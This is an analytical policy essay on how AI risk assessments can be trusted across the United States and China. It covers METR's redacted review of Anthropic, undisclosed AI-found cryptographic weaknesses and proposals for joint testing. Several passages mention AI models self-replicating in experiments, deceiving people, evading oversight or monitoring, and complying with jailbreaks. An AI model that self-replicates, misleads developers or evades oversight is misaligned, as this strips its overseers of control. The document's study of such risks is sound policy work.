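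Readers cannot check evidence that a company keeps confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed “a majority of the evidence we found most informative”. The company said it was removing confidential information “that could accelerate other AI developers”. METR could still share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

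Like METR, WHO's advisers on the origin of Covid-19 listed their missing evidence, but unlike METR, they had never seen it. METR's conclusions are therefore better informed, but readers still can't easily check them. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who is sure of METR's honesty has to rely on its judgement.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers have to trust only that the evaluators are not lying. She adds that this would expose evaluators who are too friendly to the companies, but concedes that full transparency is never achievable. For example, when METR investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, it published its methods but not its prompts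 or code.

METR has also acted as a trusted intermediary for several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the process was as follows:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
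3. The companies approved the non-public information that METR could disclose.
4. METR published one report covering all of them.

METR has to interpret the information it receives, whereas the accountants who handled CFC producers' figures only had to add them up. Readers therefore need to trust METR's competence as well as its discretion.

OpenAI says it has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Each group uses its own methods to test a particular ability or risk. The abilities and risks tested for GPT-5 included working alone for long periods, deceiving people, evading oversight and carrying out cyberattacks.

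In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that the American and British AI safety institutes had also helped test its o3 model before release. It said that it reported outside testers' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", so a foreign government that relies on those documents sees only the findings OpenAI chose to include.

None of these assessors is Chinese. METR says it belongs to a US government consortium, works with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. These ties make it harder for the Chinese government to trust METR, though they make it easier for the US, British and EU authorities.

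The law requires some disclosure, but mostly to a company's own regulators. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which must protect trade secrets. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. They must also report critical safety incidents to a state office and send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They can redact what they publish but must describe and justify the redactions. From 2027, the office is due to publish anonymized yearly totals of the incidents.

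China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers that offer services to the public to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request, and the inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential. None of the three laws gives an international assessment a right to the underlying data. An American legislature could demand more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic to get METR's full report. Other governments would see the report only if Congress shared it.

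### A discovery that outsiders cannot check

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI had helped find better attacks on two cryptographic methods: HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both attacks, so cryptographers in any country could check them for mistakes.

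Anthropic was far less open about a discovery it announced on 5 December. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the company and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

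American officials had already alluded to the discoveries on 2 December. In one statement, three agencies said the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the National Security Agency (NSA) separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. Chinese readers heard about this within hours. 凤凰网's *多家AI企业取得密码学新发现* (2026), on a large Chinese news site, noted that the two statements described the risk quite differently and that neither named the systems or companies involved. It could not establish whether the warning concerned four papers that Anthropic had published openly on 30 November about lattice cryptography, the basis of some post-quantum methods. The companies' joint statement later ruled out a connection to those papers.

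Britain's National Cyber Security Centre backed the Americans the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms. The British had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and he did not say whether they had reproduced it.

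A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the discovery is probably real. Both companies promised to move their systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. This will cost them money, and outsiders can partly check it, because anyone who connects to a company's website can see which encryption methods it offers. The companies also have reputations to lose if other mathematicians later find nothing wrong with the current encryption methods.

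But the official would have grounds to discount the rest of the evidence. The NSA already wanted operators to switch, and its rules already required new equipment for national security systems to meet its newer standards from January 2027, so it gave up little by making the announcement. A close intelligence ally that learned of the finding from Washington is hardly an independent source. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), and might gain from looking formidable.

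The official also had political reasons for doubt. In September, China's foreign ministry had rejected a call by Anthropic's chief executive for the United States to curb Chinese AI, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026). When the White House promoted the joint statement, the American intelligence director spoke of “ensuring America's leadership” in these technologies, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

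The official still could not tell which Chinese systems were at risk, how much easier the discovery made an attack, or whether American spies could already use it. Whitehouse expected the threat to remain “the domain of national security”, which is reassuring for bank customers but not for a rival government. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and a Chinese reader will assume the NSA does the same. China's main worry may therefore be that the finding is true and the United States has a head start.

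Acting on the warning does not take much trust. Suppose that speeding up the switch on a government network would cost 1 billion yuan and prevent a loss of 20 billion if the weakness proved exploitable. The faster switch is worth it if the probability of that is above 5%, so an official who was only half convinced would still order it. China could also choose its own post-quantum methods if it suspected a hidden flaw in the American standards. A warning that implied China should stop training a model would have to be much more credible, because China would give up far more by heeding it.

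The two companies could share more without giving away the method:

- They could publish a digital fingerprint of their findings, a short code computed from the full text plus some random data. It would reveal nothing useful now. Once they released the text, anyone could confirm that it had existed when they published the code.
- They could set a date for publishing the details, after most important systems have switched.
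- They could take a challenge. A cryptographer from a country that both sides trust would encrypt a random message in a way that known methods could not break, and the companies would return the message.
- They could construct a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that somebody holds a valid mathematical proof without revealing its steps.

The fingerprint would carry almost no risk, though the companies should use more than one fingerprinting method in case the weakness affects one of them. A publication date would be slightly riskier, because some systems are always late to switch away from a vulnerable algorithm. The challenge and the zero-knowledge proof would both reveal the vulnerable algorithm to whoever checked them, and that alone could help an attacker. The companies might also be unable to pass a full-strength challenge, because a flaw can be mathematically important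 without yet being practical to exploit.

Anthropic could publish the details in July because nobody was using the methods it had broken. In December the details stayed secret because the systems were in use. An assessment will often face this problem with dangerous capabilities, because the findings that matter most to governments are the riskiest to publish.

### Five ways to use private data

| Option | What it reveals | Whom readers must trust | How a rival could check |
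|---|---|---|---|
| Published sources only | What companies choose to release | The companies | Read the same documents and test released models |
| Pooled totals | Figures for the industry, but not for any one company | The companies and the body that adds up the figures | Look for conflicts with public incidents and other outside evidence |
| Confidential reading room | Conclusions and some evidence | The readers, and the company to show them everything | Question the readers |
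| Assessors of several nationalities | Conclusions that experts from different countries have agreed or disputed | Each government's own expert, and the company to show everything | Question its own expert in private |
| Tests repeated on downloadable models | Full results, but for less capable models | Nobody, for the results themselves | Run the tests in its own laboratory |

Pooled totals work for incidents and misuse, provided companies count them the same way. But so few companies build frontier models that a total may reveal one company's figure to another. If two companies report 90 incidents between them, the one that had 20 knows that its competitor had 70. Pooling can also hide the most important company's figure. METR estimated the speedup in progress at 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 across all developers. A government that saw only the second figure would have underestimated the speedup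 at at least one leading company.

A reading room would let assessors study private documents on a company's premises without taking copies. It suits evidence that would be dangerous to publish, such as the details of a biological risk test. The assessors can judge only what the company provides, so they need the right to request other documents, question staff and report any refusal. METR's arrangement with Anthropic has some of these features.

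Adding assessors of several nationalities would increase a rival's trust the most, because its government could hear from an assessor it had chosen. But as the joint Covid study showed, a multinational team helps only when all its members can see the same evidence. Some members of the UN's AI panel could not do this work because they are employed by AI companies, and OpenAI would be unlikely to show its results to a researcher from Google DeepMind.

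Tests on downloadable models require the least trust because Chinese and American laboratories could repeat each other's work. METR has evaluated models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, without the companies' involvement, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But downloadable models trail the best ones. In April 2026 DeepSeek itself estimated that its new V4 model was three to six months behind, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. Testing a downloaded model also cannot show how a company uses AI in its own research.

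An assessment could get more from these tests by combining them with private access. Assessors would run a set of tests on a downloadable model, publish everything, and then run the same tests on an unreleased model inside a company. If a Chinese laboratory got the same results on the first model, it would know that the assessors' methods worked. The assessors could still lie about the second model, so at least one of them should be someone the Chinese government trusts.

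### What companies and governments would object to

Companies will object first that access exposes trade secrets. They have a point, because evidence about the pace of research can show competitors what works. METR found it hard even to describe some of Anthropic's redactions without revealing information it had agreed to withhold. But assessors usually need to know what a model can do, and seldom how the company trained it. A company could release a test score or a rate of progress while keeping its training methods private.

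Outsiders can also check whether a company has redacted too much. METR (2026) did something similar when it read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the redactions in a public review. An international team could publish a similar opinion, and any member could be free to say that a redaction was unjustified.

Security is a more serious objection, because a body that collects secrets from several companies attracts thieves. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. Leaving the documents on each company's own machines reduces this danger, since the assessors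 then hold much less to steal. It does not stop an assessor from remembering a simple but important idea, such as a cryptographic weakness that one sentence might be enough to reveal.

Governments will cite export controls and espionage as objections to giving foreign assessors access. American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even within the United States, so a Chinese assessor might need a licence that the US government would not grant. American officials would also suspect that any assessor Beijing trusted was reporting to Chinese intelligence. Chinese officials would have similar suspicions about Americans who asked to see inside DeepSeek.

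China would still have reasons to want the information. In September its minister of state security named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). An American official could object that Chinese hackers would learn what to copy from detailed test results for these models.

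Both governments could start with questions whose answers would help with safety but be of little use for attack, such as whether a model tried to evade monitoring during a test. Assessors from third countries could handle the most sensitive material, much as the test-ban treaty provides for inspections. Neither government could then question one of its own nationals about what the assessors saw, but each could help choose the assessors and supply some of the tests. Both would also find it hard to defend such a system at home unless the other's companies admitted assessors on the same terms.

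## Suspicion between the United States and China

Even if companies shared their private data, the United States and China would still doubt each other's motives. Critics in the two countries voice four suspicions about shared AI science: that a warning is a pretext for slowing a competitor, that an assessment is a way to collect intelligence, that its authors or funders have an agenda, and that it puts rich countries' fears above other countries' development. A remedy for one suspicion often does nothing for another. Neutral funding, for example, would not reassure an official worried about spies.

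### Four suspicions

Both governments suspect that safety arguments are a pretext for gaining a competitive advantage. Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could keep it from catching up, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on safety grounds in an essay that also warned that the United States and other countries would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI. A Chinese reader could easily infer that the proposed slowdown was meant to keep China behind. President Trump has resisted calls to slow down because he thinks it would help China catch up, according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026).

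Each country can reasonably fear being held back, because limits on chip exports slow only China and a pause by American companies alone would slow only the United States. Even a rule that applied to everyone would not be neutral. Requiring all developers to stop at the same level of capability would eventually let the country behind catch up, while slowing them all by the same proportion would keep the leader ahead. Even if an assessment recommends neither rule, supporters of either one can use its findings to argue for it.

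American policy gives China more reason for this suspicion. Negotiators kept chip export controls out of the September talks on AI, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). In November, days before Trump spoke about AI in Shenzhen, the United States moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026).

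The best evidence for the suspicion about intelligence comes from former US officials, who have argued that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). This argument may help to win over sceptics in Washington, but it could also reinforce Chinese officials' suspicion. American officials have a similar worry. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of “malicious campaigns” to copy American models by training on their output. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew, and China called the accusation groundless. An official who believes the accusation will expect Chinese developers to exploit detailed test results as well.

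Accusations of a hidden agenda target different people in each country. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a largely admiring commentary from Shanghai, notes that the UN panel's donors are three rich countries and a foundation, and expresses the hope that such support will bring more than “the input of agendas”. In the United States, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to shape regulation in its favour. An assessment that relies on Anthropic's evidence is open to the same charge.

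China makes the complaint about development partly on behalf of other countries. Fudan's commentary praises the UN panel for putting developing countries at the centre and warns against governance that reflects only “the concerns of the most advanced players”. Many developing countries made the same complaint when they asked the panel for technology and training. China also stands to gain, because its companies supply many of the downloadable models that such countries can afford to adapt.

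### What the two governments want from AI science

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for the United States to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. It complained that many of these bodies' proposals on AI were burdensome, promoted cultural agendas at odds with American values, or reflected lobbying by Chinese companies. The administration did want the dangers of frontier models assessed, but it gave the job to an American agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tests Chinese models. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. In February 2026 the administration voted against the UN panel's members and declined to back the International AI Safety Report.

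In October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force called the “Super Intelligence Force” and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, the *Washington Examiner* reported. If the task force handles scientific exchanges with China, Chinese officials will be dealing with the head of US intelligence, which is unlikely to ease their fears of spying.

On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was “almost completely good” but had “some bad elements” that needed careful management. He then said, “we oppose any form of robust regulation” (IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). The administration seems to see international science as a first step towards international rules, although opposing regulation does not rule out a scientific assessment.

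China takes nearly the opposite view of international bodies. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan, also from July 2025, it supported the creation of the UN panel and treated the United Nations as the main forum for governing AI. On the day China released the plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). An American sceptic would reply that China prefers the UN because it has many allies there, and that a headquarters in Shanghai would add to China's influence.

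The UN panel's July report was well received in China. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, repeated Yoshua Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and did not dispute it. Fudan's commentary said the report moved the debate from competing opinions to evidence. It welcomed the panel's two Chinese members and its recognition of the importance of Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. It also argued that companies' assessments of their own systems were “far from enough” and called for independent testing.

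China received the panel better than the American government did, but it gave up nothing by doing so. The report places few demands on Chinese companies in particular, and many of its findings on concentrated power concern the United States. Fudan's commentary also suggested that future work examine export controls on chips. If the panel took up that suggestion, American officials would probably see it as proof of a Chinese agenda.

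### Talks through the trade channel

The Trump administration rejects international bodies but has opened direct talks with China about AI risk. The two presidents discussed the idea in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that the United States could hold such talks because it was “in the lead” (CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026), which suggests that it might not be willing to talk if China were ahead.

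Officials held the first dialogue in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. When Xi visited Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents.

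The White House announced a “Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue” that would next meet “by November”, while the Chinese State Council announced an “AI Dialogue” that would meet “in November” (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House even said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The difference is harmless, but it shows that the two governments can describe the same agreement differently within a day. Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

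Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the United States and China should first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. Otherwise, it said, there would be no basis for further coordination. It also wanted deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report them.

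In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). The governments also plan to exchange best practices for testing models (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). The international assessments also study these questions, so the United States seems to object less to the subject than to discussing it in a body it does not control. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next meeting as due that month.

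Handling AI through the trade channel gives it the attention of senior officials, but either side could then withhold test results to win a concession on tariffs or another issue. A direct line helps only if someone answers it. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

### What scientists have signed together

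Scientists have found it easier to agree. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that has continued for seven years, and reports that Americans and Chinese share concerns about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a separate series of meetings that began in Britain in October 2023, have produced public statements. Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell convened the meetings with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University.

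In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" for AI. Under these, no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its developers about its ability to do any of these things. In Venice that September, participants asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them.

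The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May 2025, came from a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from leading American companies and Chinese universities. It divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after deployment. It also identified work that competitors could share without giving up an advantage, such as ways to verify claims about a model. The participants agreed on research questions, which is easier than agreeing on answers, but two parallel assessments would need a shared list of questions.

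After these statements, the two governments sometimes took steps that resembled what the scientists had asked for. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 incident channel looks like a small part of the emergency preparations proposed in Venice. But officials had their own reasons for both steps, and there is no good evidence that the scientists persuaded them. The two governments did not adopt the Beijing red lines, and two years later Yuyuan Tantian was asking them to define a serious loss of control.

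The statements show less about scientific opinion in the two countries than a long list of names suggests, because people who think the risks are exaggerated have little reason to attend such meetings. Bengio, Yao and Zhang also work on the International AI Safety Report, so its agreement with the statements is not independent evidence.

### The same questions in two countries

Tests of AI models are a better guide than signatures. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which assessed Chinese and American models for seven kinds of risk. It put each model in a green zone (suitable for routine use), a yellow zone (needing stronger safeguards) or a red zone (too dangerous to develop or deploy further). No model reached the red zone. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most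 models belonged in the yellow zone.

American companies had reached a similar judgement. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make such weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent in July. The Shanghai laboratory drew partly on tests developed in the West, which makes the results easier to compare but less independent.

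Chinese and British findings on AI self-replication seemed to conflict. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a December 2024 paper from Fudan University, reported that a Meta model had copied itself in 50% of trials and an Alibaba model in 90%. A few months later, Britain's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, which concluded that models could do many of the steps needed to replicate themselves but did not yet pose a credible threat of doing so.

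The Fudan and British researchers tested different things. In the Fudan experiment, a model succeeded if it started a working copy of itself on a computer where its files were already available. The British researchers also tested whether a model could obtain computing power, steal its own files from a protected system and keep the copy running. Both results could be right, and a government could quote whichever one suited it. A joint assessment would have had to agree on a definition of success before testing began.

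A third comparison concerns jailbreaks, instructions designed to get around a model's safeguards. In September 2025 CAISI found that a common jailbreak led DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. DeepSeek also reported in *Nature* that month that jailbreaks made its R1 model much more likely to give harmful answers, but compared it with OpenAI's older GPT-4o and rated its ordinary level of safety as moderate and about the same. When CAISI's results came out, the American commerce secretary presented them as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, which made it easier for Chinese readers to dismiss a finding that DeepSeek had partly confirmed.

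These comparisons cover only a few risks, and companies have since replaced the models tested. But the comparisons suggest that Chinese and American researchers agree fairly well when they run similar tests, and that many apparent disagreements come from different definitions and from how governments present the results.

### Five remedies

The easiest remedy is to give respected scientists from both countries visible roles. Fudan's commentary singled out the UN panel's two Chinese members and said their participation made the assessment more comprehensive, so their presence evidently mattered to at least some Chinese readers. But the panel's list also included two Americans, and the United States still voted against it. Visible scientists are also easy to pressure, and an official may suspect a compatriot who signs a foreign-led report of disloyalty.

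A neutral host would ease fears about who controls an assessment. Singapore brought together researchers from American companies and Chinese universities in 2025, when either country might have struggled to host them. But that meeting produced research priorities, and a host that depends on trade with both countries might be less willing to publish a finding that embarrassed one of them. A neutral host would also do little to reassure an American administration that objects to international bodies wherever they meet.

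Pooled funding would make it harder to link a donor to a finding. If no donor could give more than 10% of the budget, an assessment would need at least ten donors, but the UN panel has named only four. Rich countries would still provide most of the money, so the complaint about them would remain. A large pool also has to cope with donors withdrawing, as the climate panel has discovered. The evidence that pooling would help is thin, because criticism of the UN panel's donors shows that funding can damage trust but doesn't show that different funding would create it.

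With parallel assessments, each country would answer the same questions separately and publish its answers, and scientists from both would then explain the differences in public. The invented official from the beginning, who puts the chance of a danger at 20%, shows why this could be powerful. The official thinks that foreign and domestic scientists both detect 90% of real dangers, but expects false alarms 60% of the time from the foreigners and only 10% of the time from compatriots. If the two groups make mistakes independently, the official should respond like this:

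| What the official hears | Estimated chance of danger |
|---|---|
| Foreign warning only | 27% |
| Domestic warning only | 69% |
| Both warnings | 77% |
| Foreign warning, but domestic scientists find no danger | 4% |

These numbers follow from starting odds of 1 to 4. The foreign warning multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, and the domestic warning multiplies them by 90/10, or 9. Together they give odds of about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. A domestic finding of no danger divides the odds by 9 instead.

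Almost all of the persuasion comes from the domestic assessment. As the last row shows, a government that pressured its own scientists to find no risk could therefore cancel the effect of an accurate foreign warning. Publishing the methods would make this harder, because foreign scientists could point to the step where the domestic assessment went wrong, but domestic readers would have to be willing to listen to them.

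Running the same tests separately leaves less room for such pressure. National AI safety institutes have tried this several times since 2024, without China. In their first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes found that small differences in method could change the results. The two laboratories would therefore have to agree beforehand on the model version, the instructions, the scoring and how large a difference in results matters. Suppose each laboratory tries to jailbreak a model 100 times, and one succeeds 8% of the time and the other 14%. Chance could easily explain that gap. If the gap were the same after 1,000 attempts each, chance probably could not explain it, and the laboratories would need to look for a difference in their methods.

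This remedy fits what the two governments have already agreed to discuss, and requires the least trust. But once a test is public, developers can train their models to pass it, and a good test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack may also show people how to build a model that can. Each laboratory could keep part of its test secret until both had finished, which would solve the first problem but not the second. Neither laboratory could test models that the other country's companies have not released.

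### When a government believes a report and rejects it anyway

A government may believe a report's findings but reject the report because endorsing it would hurt the government's interests. All five remedies assume instead that the government doubts the findings. If the United States endorsed a report finding that current methods cannot reliably control advanced AI, opponents could quote it in support of a slowdown that Trump has refused. If China endorsed a finding about the dangers of downloadable models, it would be admitting a problem with its companies' most successful exports.

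A government can reject a scientific finding in public and still be concerned about it in private. Chinese officials, for example, cracked down on illegal CFC-11 but never accepted the foreign scientists' figure. The American position on AI is somewhat similar. The administration declined to back an international report on AI risks, then proposed a system for warning China about AI incidents that could threaten national security.

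This argument is easy to abuse, since anyone can claim that a government secretly agrees with them. The American proposal could also reflect advice from US agencies rather than any international report. Actions that put a government at some disadvantage are better evidence of its views than its speeches or its absence from a list of supporters. One example would be either government using the new channel between Washington and Beijing to report an incident that embarrassed its own companies.
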